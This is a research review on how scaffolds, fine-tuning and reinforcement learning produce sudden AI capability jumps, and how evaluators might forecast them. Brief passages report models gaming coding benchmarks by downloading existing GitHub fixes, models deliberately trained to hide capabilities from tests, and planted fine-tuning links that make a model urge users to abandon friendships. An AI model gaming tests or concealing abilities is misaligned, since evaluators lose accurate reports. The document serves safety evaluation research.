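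The calculation has four steps. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement added. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the improvement would reach that second score. Then divide C′ by C. If S(C) is the score without the improvement and S*(C) the score with it,

$$S(C') = S^{*}(C), \qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

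With an agent scaffold called LATS, GPT-3.5 scored higher on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's benefit was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute. The scaffold also increased the computation per answer about 80-fold.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. These results were a useful warning in 2023 that people who could not afford to train a frontier model might still make one considerably more capable. Davidson and colleagues recommended that evaluators test with the best enhancements available and leave a margin for later ones.

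The individual numbers are much less reliable, because the team ran no experiments of its own and took scores from other papers. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their new method looks best. Many of the comparison models were also not trained with the best balance of size and data. PaLM 540B, for instance, was trained on too little text for its size, which inflated the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting. Newer models gave lower estimates.

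Some estimates also extrapolated from very few data points. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler scaffold. Davidson and colleagues had data from only two models on how training compute affected the score, and the one trained with ten times as much compute had scored 15 points more. They calculated that LATS was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400, and called the estimate very uncertain. If ten times the compute had added 20 points instead of 15, the factor would have been about 90.

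The biggest problem with using this measure for capability jumps is that it can be undefined. If no amount of training compute would let a model do the task without the tool, C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues recognised this and gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they reviewed.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

Running the same model in two scaffolds and comparing the scores avoids these extrapolations. ARC Prize did this in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players have to work out by playing. Players score higher if they need fewer actions.

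ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can continue from it.

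| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came at different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to about 80 points. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. With reasoning off, a model presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so better handling of the game history probably accounts for part of the gain.

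OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with an incomplete record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

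One of those games shows a clear capability jump. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past its first level, but Sol completed all six in OpenAI's harness. Partial credit for levels completed would not have predicted this, because no model had got far enough to earn more. Some caution is reasonable because OpenAI was testing its own model with features of a product it sells, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

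Part of the gain comes from restoring the models' access to their earlier reasoning, which OpenAI trains them to work with and ARC Prize's Standard harness removed. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep that harness, because it tests every developer's models under the same conditions. But the higher score is more relevant for warning of dangerous capabilities, because someone misusing a model would probably use the settings its developer recommends.

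Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so about 37 of the apparent 92 points of progress came from the change of harness.

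### A mathematics system built from several agents

Google's AI co-mathematician combines most of the components of a scaffold. A coordinating agent divides a problem among parallel workstreams, which can search the literature, run code and call on other agents. Reviewer agents check the results and send flawed arguments back for revision. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system uses standard Gemini models with no special training.

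In a test reported in May 2026, a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model alone had scored 19%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. The system solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but failed on two that others had solved.

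The comparison mixes the effect of the scaffold's organisation with that of extra computation. Epoch usually tests models in its own scaffold, which provides a Python interpreter and limits the number of tokens, whereas the co-mathematician had its own tools and no token limit. Some of its agents also used Gemini Deep Think, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately from Gemini 3.1 Pro on their internal benchmark. The 29-point gain is therefore good evidence of what developers can get out of existing models, but weak evidence about which component produced the gain.

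The 20-step calculation assumed that a checker catches the same share of errors on every attempt. The system's failures also show that this assumption can fail, because retrying until a checker accepts the answer can select for mistakes that the checker misses. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated review sometimes produced an argument that was still wrong, but with errors the reviewer could no longer detect. At other times the agents never agreed, and their revisions made less and less sense.

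### Swapping scaffolds on software tasks

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three software engineering scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, in a controlled experiment with repeated runs. It tests seven models on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix a reported problem in a real code repository and hidden tests grade the result. Claude Code and OpenCode have specialised tools for reading and editing files and condense long histories, while mini-SWE-agent only lets the model run shell commands.

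Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same scaffold to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same percentage as rerunning the test with nothing changed. Changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, run with four of the models, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of 12 comparisons.

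There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. A likely reason is that OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two scored within 2 points of each other on the larger set.

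*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports that, on 50 command-line tasks, the same model's pass rates with different scaffolds were within 8 percentage points of each other, even though the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Most of the differences in pass rate were too small to distinguish from chance.

Every scaffold in the two studies could already run commands and show the model the results, which a model needs in order to work in a repository, so neither study measured the gain from having a scaffold compared with having none. Scores can differ little between working scaffolds and still drop sharply when an essential part is missing or badly connected. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one scaffold's score went from 19.1% to 73.4% when researchers replaced a minimal connection to the benchmark with a full one.

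A new tool can also raise scores without making the model better at the task. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the existing fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

### Whether better models gain less from scaffolds

A common view is that scaffolds matter less as models improve, because stronger models plan and check their own work without being told to. Liu and Han's results for Claude models fit this view. Of the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Opus 5, or running it in a year-old version of Claude Code, changed its results by at most one task.

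METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also reports that neither of these more specialised scaffolds seemed to outperform METR's default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

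Reports on earlier models describe larger effects. *Position* (2026) cites differences of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4. The apparent decline over time may have other causes, because the older figures come from public results in which more than the scaffold may have changed. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) warns that such results often also differ in reasoning settings and the number of retries.

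*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, testing three open-weight models on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. But the two stronger models scored close to 100%, which left little room for the scaffold to make a difference. Measuring the percentage reduction in failures from the worst scaffold to the best avoids much of this problem.

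| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Share of failures removed | Hard tasks solved (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 21% | 43 to 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 42% | 41 to 45 |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 47% | 21 to 32 |

By this measure, the choice of scaffold mattered almost as much for Kimi K3 as for Inkling. The GLM-5.3 difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The shrinking spread is therefore partly a ceiling effect, and harder tasks might restore some of it.

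By contrast, Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models often gained more from these methods than smaller ones. Both patterns can occur. The table below uses the earlier 20-step task, with a checker that catches 92% of errors, and varies the model's per-step accuracy.

| First-attempt success per step | Without checking | With checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 3% | 3 points |
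| 50% | 0% | 21% | 21 points |
| 80% | 1% | 67% | 66 points |
| 95% | 36% | 92% | 56 points |
| 99% | 82% | 98% | 17 points |

Adding a checker helps most at intermediate model ability, where the score without checking is still close to zero, because weaker models make too many errors for the checker to correct and stronger models make few. A scaffold that adds little to this year's best model on today's benchmark could therefore add a lot on a harder task that the model now almost always fails.

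The 2026 results support the claim that gains from scaffolds shrink as models get stronger, but only for coding, when evaluators swap one working scaffold for another. Astra is much stronger than Sol, yet it still gained at least 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved more of its earlier work.

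## Fine-tuning as a source of jumps and as a test for them

Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, by training the model further on examples of a task. A few hundred to a few thousand examples can take a model from chance to real success. This is very little text compared with pre-training. A thousand examples of 300 tokens each total 300,000 tokens, or 0.00003% of a trillion-token training run.

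Fine-tuning, like pre-training, makes the correct text in each example more probable. This can raise the model's test score by teaching it the test's format, by making it more likely to use a skill it already has, or by teaching it a skill it lacked.

Suppose three models score zero on a test of 500 puzzles, and all score 60% after training on 1,000 similar puzzles (invented figures). Model A could already solve most of them but wrote its answers in a format the grader rejected. Model B could solve them too, but used the right method in only one attempt in 2,000. Model C had no method that worked and learned one from the examples. Before this training, an evaluator could have discovered A's ability by reading its answers, and B's by sampling several thousand attempts. Neither check would have revealed anything about C.

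The score after fine-tuning is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether the skill was latent or absent. It does show that anyone who has 1,000 examples and can train the model can produce the skill, which is often what a safety evaluator needs to know. Very small gains are weaker evidence of the skill, because fine-tuning also teaches a model which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

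### How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Charlie Snell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, uses these gains to forecast capabilities. The aim is to use models that all score at chance on a task to predict how low pre-training loss must fall before later models succeed with few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights don't change.

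Snell and colleagues tested saved checkpoints from the training runs of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were at or very close to chance on all four, while the larger models rose above chance before the end of training. The team could therefore make forecasts from the small model and check them against the larger ones.

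After fine-tuning, scores still stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, but this threshold was higher than before fine-tuning, so weaker models could pass it. More fine-tuning data raised it further. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same both before and after fine-tuning, which extends Du and colleagues' loss threshold to fine-tuned models.

The team described the score with a bent line:

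$$\text{Perf}(L) = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

L is the model's pre-training loss and E is the loss at which the score leaves chance. B is the score at chance, and A is the number of points gained for each unit that L falls below E. A second formula, the emergence law, describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

$$E(D) = k \cdot \log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants k, α and C differ from task to task, and have to come from experiments.

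### From fine-tuned scores to a few-shot forecast

Nobody can observe E directly, because each fine-tuning run produces only one score for one combination of loss and data. Snell and colleagues therefore put the second formula into the first:

$$\text{Perf}(L, D) = A \cdot \max\left(k \log(D)^{\alpha} + C - L,\ 0\right) + B$$

They then went through four steps:

1. Take six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model.
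2. Fine-tune each on the full training set and on random subsets of it, often down to a few hundred examples.
3. Fit all five constants to the resulting scores at once, giving more weight to the smaller subsets.
4. Set D to the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt, which was between five and seven, and calculate E.

The table below shows a worked example of this with invented constants: k = 0.005, α = 2, C = 1.80, A = 50 points and B = 25%. It uses natural logarithms and a model with a loss of 1.95.

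| Examples (D) | Point of emergence (E) | Score of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.20 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 2.09 | 32% |
| 500 | 1.99 | 27% |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.81 | 25% (chance) |

An evaluator would measure the values in the first three rows and the scores of other checkpoints, then calculate E in the last row. The forecast is that a model will start to succeed with a few-shot prompt once its loss falls below 1.81. On a logarithmic scale, 500 examples is farther from five than from 8,000, so the forecast extends well beyond the data and depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Replacing log(D) with D in the emergence law generally made the team's forecasts worse.

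The last step also treats an example in the prompt like a fine-tuning example, although the two work differently. The forecasts barely changed when the team varied the final value of D within a reasonable range, so this simplification mattered little.

### How accurate the forecasts are, and how early

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). All four main forecasts succeeded. The lead in the last column compares the compute used to train the earliest checkpoint that scored above chance with the compute used to train the strongest model needed for the earliest successful forecast.

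| Task | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Error | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3x |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9x |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9x |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3x |

This is an impressive result for models that showed almost no ability without fine-tuning, but 0.1 nats is a wide margin, equal to the difference in loss between Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. The team's 90% uncertainty ranges also missed the true value for MMLU and CoLA. The CoLA error is more worrying for safety, because the ability appeared in weaker models than the forecast implied.

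The lead of about four times the compute holds for only two of the four tasks, and even the best lead would not cover the roughly tenfold step in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Snell and colleagues contrast their lead with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which applied to abilities smaller models already showed.

Forecasts made from earlier checkpoints can fail badly. On MMLU, the error was 0.08 nats when the latest two checkpoints were left out and 0.66 nats when the latest three were. The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. The team drew two random subsets of each size, and on CommonsenseQA the forecast was off by 1.56 nats using only one set of draws and by 0.04 nats using only the other. Someone making a real forecast would not know in advance whether the error would be large or small.

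In a harder test, the team tried to forecast how large a LLaMA 2 model would have to be to start succeeding on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. With a few-shot prompt, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. The forecast was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody has been able to check the forecast.

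### The need for task data

The method requires many examples of the task done correctly. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions. A dangerous capability would require hundreds of examples of successful attacks or weapon designs. Collecting these would be hazardous, and none exist for a capability that no person or model has yet shown. Training on a safer substitute avoids the hazard, but the resulting forecast is for the substitute rather than the dangerous capability.

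Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to agents. Their formulas may not carry over to other architectures or training methods. The method forecasts how later base models will perform when prompted, but it does not estimate how much reinforcement learning would add to the current one.

Evaluators can also learn from fine-tuning without fitting a curve. If a few thousand examples lift a model well above chance, the capability is already available to anyone who can fine-tune it the same way. A failure to learn is weaker evidence that the capability is out of reach. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a small model with an internal map of cities. Fine-tuning on certain tasks failed to place a group of invented cities on that map, although a model that saw the same cities from the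 start of pre-training placed them without difficulty.

How fast a model learns a new task also depends on how it performs the tasks it already knows. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took small networks that had mastered addition and fine-tuned them on subtraction. One network learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. Another, which spread the addition calculation more widely across its neurons, took 1,540. Because both had mastered addition, testing them on it would not have shown which would learn subtraction faster.

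### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that further pre-training would have caused anyway or brings out abilities the model already has. They did find that the change to the weights can be very simple. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them, and even its most restricted version moved the point of emergence on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did. Training a short sequence of artificial prompt tokens, with the weights left alone, hardly moved it. The LoRA result fits the earlier evidence that weak models mostly lacked practice with MMLU's format, but it doesn't prove that explanation, since a simple correction to every layer can still teach a model something new.

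Other researchers compare circuits before and after fine-tuning. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Early studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the changes as shallow edits, and *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found the same kind of strengthening on a task where the model chooses which of two names completes a sentence.

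The choice of task may explain this finding. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, point out that GPT-2 already gets about 98% on the name task, so it has little left to learn from fine-tuning. They instead fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of mathematics problem, such as arithmetic and least common multiples, with 2,000 to 5,000 examples of each. The models initially did badly on these problems. Most components of the circuits stayed the same during fine-tuning, but the connections changed two to three times as much as the components. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build new circuits largely by rewiring existing parts.

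This alone does not show that the models learned new skills, because circuits also change when there is no new skill to learn. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) followed the circuits of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B throughout fine-tuning. Many important components changed even on tasks the models had already mastered, and the attention heads changed more than the layers that store most factual knowledge. A circuit may also matter less than it appears to. In some of the tests in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), removing random components did as much damage as removing the same number from the supposed circuit.

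A short trial run can give more information about what fine-tuning will do than inspecting the base model can. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic but allowed only 20% of its weights to change. Accuracy reached 44% when they chose those weights at random, 56% when they chose the ones that seemed most important in the base model, and 87% when they chose them after a trial run on 1% of the data at a very low learning rate. The trial run showed where the skill would form, but it did not test whether a model could learn it.

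### Reasoning learned from another model's solutions

Developers often fine-tune a model on long solutions written by a stronger one. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether this teaches new ways of reasoning or only when to use those the base model already has. The base model wrote the solution, and the researchers compared its choice of each token with the trained model's. Where the choices differed, the researchers could add one of 5 to 15 vectors to the base model's activations, each meant to trigger one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They used the trained model's activations to select the vector.

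For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this steering closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the trained one. It closed only about 11% for four models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions and a fifth that had both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on such solutions installs new mechanisms, although they acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what those models learned.

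Two of the trained models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so they allow a closer comparison. On GSM8K, the base model scored about 69%, and the version fine-tuned on another model's solutions scored 98%. Steering based on the version trained by reinforcement learning raised the base model's score to 96%, so the base model could nearly match the fine-tuned version without any new mechanisms that fine-tuning installed. On the harder MATH500 problems, the same steering reached 82%, compared with 98% for the fine-tuned version, so new learning may account for more of the gain there.

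Some changes don't fit neatly into either category. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach. They found an activation pattern in base Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when added to a fine-tuned version, but not when added to the base model. The base model already had the pattern, and fine-tuning gave it a new use. This evidence covers only one model and one part of the mechanism, but it shows why it can be hard to say whether a skill existed before fine-tuning.

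### Behaviours that only one kind of fine-tuning brings out

Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour unrelated to the training examples. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* that this can depend on which behaviour the examples teach. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated habits and mixed them with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. They trained a model on this mixture, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the habits.

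After training on the documents alone, the models showed no sign of urging users to let their friendships fade. They began to do so after fine-tuning on the duck style, while models that had never seen the documents did not after the same fine-tuning. A second character studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and a third likes owls and acacia trees. All three pairs of habits became linked in both models tested.

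The team then fine-tuned one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on six similar habits, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. The second habit appeared in 0–10% of responses, compared with 49–93% after fine-tuning on the habit from the documents. An evaluator who tried only these six could therefore have concluded that fine-tuning the model was fairly safe.

The links could also form a chain. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of responses. No document mentioned both the duck style and whisky, so a search for both would have found nothing.

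These experiments concern behaviour rather than skill. Any capable chatbot can already recommend whisky or advise someone to drop a friend, and fine-tuning changed only whether it did so. The researchers also planted the links themselves, and don't know whether similar ones form in ordinary pre-training. Even so, the results are a reason to test a model after several kinds of fine-tuning, including the kinds its users are likely to do. If the same selectivity applies to skills, the choice of substitute task matters when evaluators can't train on the dangerous task itself.

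Prompting may be an easier way to look for such links. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the model to adopt the first habit, with no further training, the second appeared in 45–56% of responses. An evaluator would still have to guess which habit to ask for. A developer can also deliberately train a model not to show a capability in tests, and a low score would then be no evidence that the capability is absent.

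## Reinforcement learning on tasks the base model never solves

Fine-tuning needs examples of the task done correctly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts and the developer needs only a way to check them. The check might be the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. A developer can therefore train a model on a task nobody has demonstrated to it, as long as some of its attempts score better than others.

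GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments in this section, works in steps. In each step, it takes a batch of problems and samples a group of attempts at each one. A checker gives attempt i a reward r_i of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A_i is the advantage of attempt i. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a group of 16 attempts with one success, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success.

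If all 16 attempts at a task fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the group's mean and there is nothing to reinforce. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) follow the common practice of leaving such groups out of the update.

### Successes that testing misses and training finds

Training involves far more attempts than most tests. Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, which started from a pass@128 of 0%, used 16 attempts on each of 48 problems per training step, or 768 attempts. Suppose the model's true success rate is 1 in 10,000. Training would then produce one success about every 13 steps on average. A test of 128 attempts on one puzzle would find no successes 99% of the time, and even the team's full test of 12,800 attempts across 100 puzzles would find none 28% of the time.

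A few successes can start a rapid rise. Suppose, for illustration, that each success raises the success rate on the whole family of puzzles by 10% of its current value. The first success takes 13 steps on average, the second takes 13/1.1, the third takes 13/1.1², and so on.

| Rise in success rate | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 129 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 13 |
| 1% to 10% | about 1 |

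Each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before, because more successes produce faster learning. On an ordinary chart, the reward would look flat for well over 100 steps and then shoot up. A logarithmic chart, or a count of successes, would show the rise much earlier. The calculation assumes that a success on one puzzle helps with the others, which is not always true.

### The view that training sharpens existing ability

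Many researchers doubt that this kind of training adds anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

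An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more reliable on some problems while leaving it unable to solve others that the base model sometimes solved. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

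With many attempts, a model can reach a correct number through wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 of these problems, and 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, five of six did, excluding one unclear case. The samples are small, but programming results support the same conclusion, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

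In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested which questions each model could solve, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the starting model did. The last column below gives the gains as a share of the questions the starting model never solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Share of unsolved questions gained |
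|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because a model with a very low success rate on a question may solve it in one test and miss it in another. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is probably real.

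The losses are not inevitable. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to the same problems, it solved at least as many questions as before on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced the number on four. Newer training recipes also do better. *CurveRL* (2026), which reweights training problems, reports higher pass@k than the base model in nine of ten comparisons, while ordinary GRPO fell below the base model to varying degrees. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing problems by difficulty often raised pass@k at both small and large k.

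ProRL, the first model in the table, comes from a team that argued for the opposite view. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with GRPO for much longer than usual, adding measures to keep its attempts varied. They claimed that this expanded what the model could do, especially on puzzles where it started out weak. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, found evidence for both views. On one hard graph-colouring task, the success rate in a single attempt rose from 12% for the base model to 96% for ProRL, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

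### From zero to nearly 100% in DELTA

Questions from public benchmarks are a poor test of whether training can teach something new, because pre-training text may contain similar ones. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of generated programming problems. In the family with a pass@128 of 0%, the model writes a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It can use only two kinds of component. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and branches on it, and the other adds a colour to the end. The researchers used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

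Sun and colleagues first rewarded only programs that passed every test, and training stalled. They then restarted training with the share of tests passed as the reward. This partial credit lets the algorithm compare programs even when none passes every test. After about 100 steps, they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward.

| Stage | Reward | Length | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
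| Direct training | Pass or fail | | No progress |
| Warm-up | Share of tests passed | About 100 steps | Below 0.01% |
| Plateau | Pass or fail | About 450 steps | Below 1% |
| After the jump | Pass or fail | | Nearly 100% |

The stall suggests that the starting success rate was well below 1 in 10,000, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have given direct training seven or eight successes in its first 100 steps. The success rate may also have risen during the apparent plateau. At 768 attempts per step, a rate of 0.01% gives one success every 13 steps, and a rate of 1% gives nearly eight per step. The rate could rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, and still look like zero on a chart that runs to 100%.

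Partial credit was essential for training but predicted success poorly. It rose during the warm-up and then levelled off, with almost no program passing every test. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, it also rose modestly and levelled off, but no program ever passed every test. An evaluator watching the partial score would have seen that the model could learn something about both families, but not that it would master one and fail the other, or when. One reason may be that a program that accepts every robot passes every test where acceptance is the right answer, without checking the tape.

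Practice on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were the right puzzles. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised recognising patterns in the tape, and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally hard. The first version then mastered the target family, while the second version's success rate stayed low. A developer who had tried only the binary puzzles might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the target family.

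Sun and colleagues saw the jump again with a 14-billion-parameter model on the same family of puzzles, and with the original model on programs that simulate bouncing balls. On the simulations, success on the training problems rose to about 70% around step 200. The trained model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, compared with almost none before training. It still failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with perfectly repeating paths.

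### Why reward can stay flat and then rise

The combined simulation problems fit another account of how reinforcement learning adds ability. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of 2025 work by Lifan Yuan and others, a model picks up individual skills in fine-tuning and learns to combine them through reinforcement learning. For example, a model that can already compute f(x) and g(x) may learn to compute f(g(x)).

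Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed how a simplified transformer learns such combinations. It starts with a state and a list of instructions, and has to apply them one at a time and report the final state. It already knows how to carry out each instruction, but must learn which one comes next. Let L be the number of instructions and Δ the model's margin on each step, roughly the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. Once the model begins to favour the right instruction,

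$$\text{success rate} \approx \Delta^{L}, \qquad \text{learning signal} \propto \Delta^{L}\,(1-\Delta).$$

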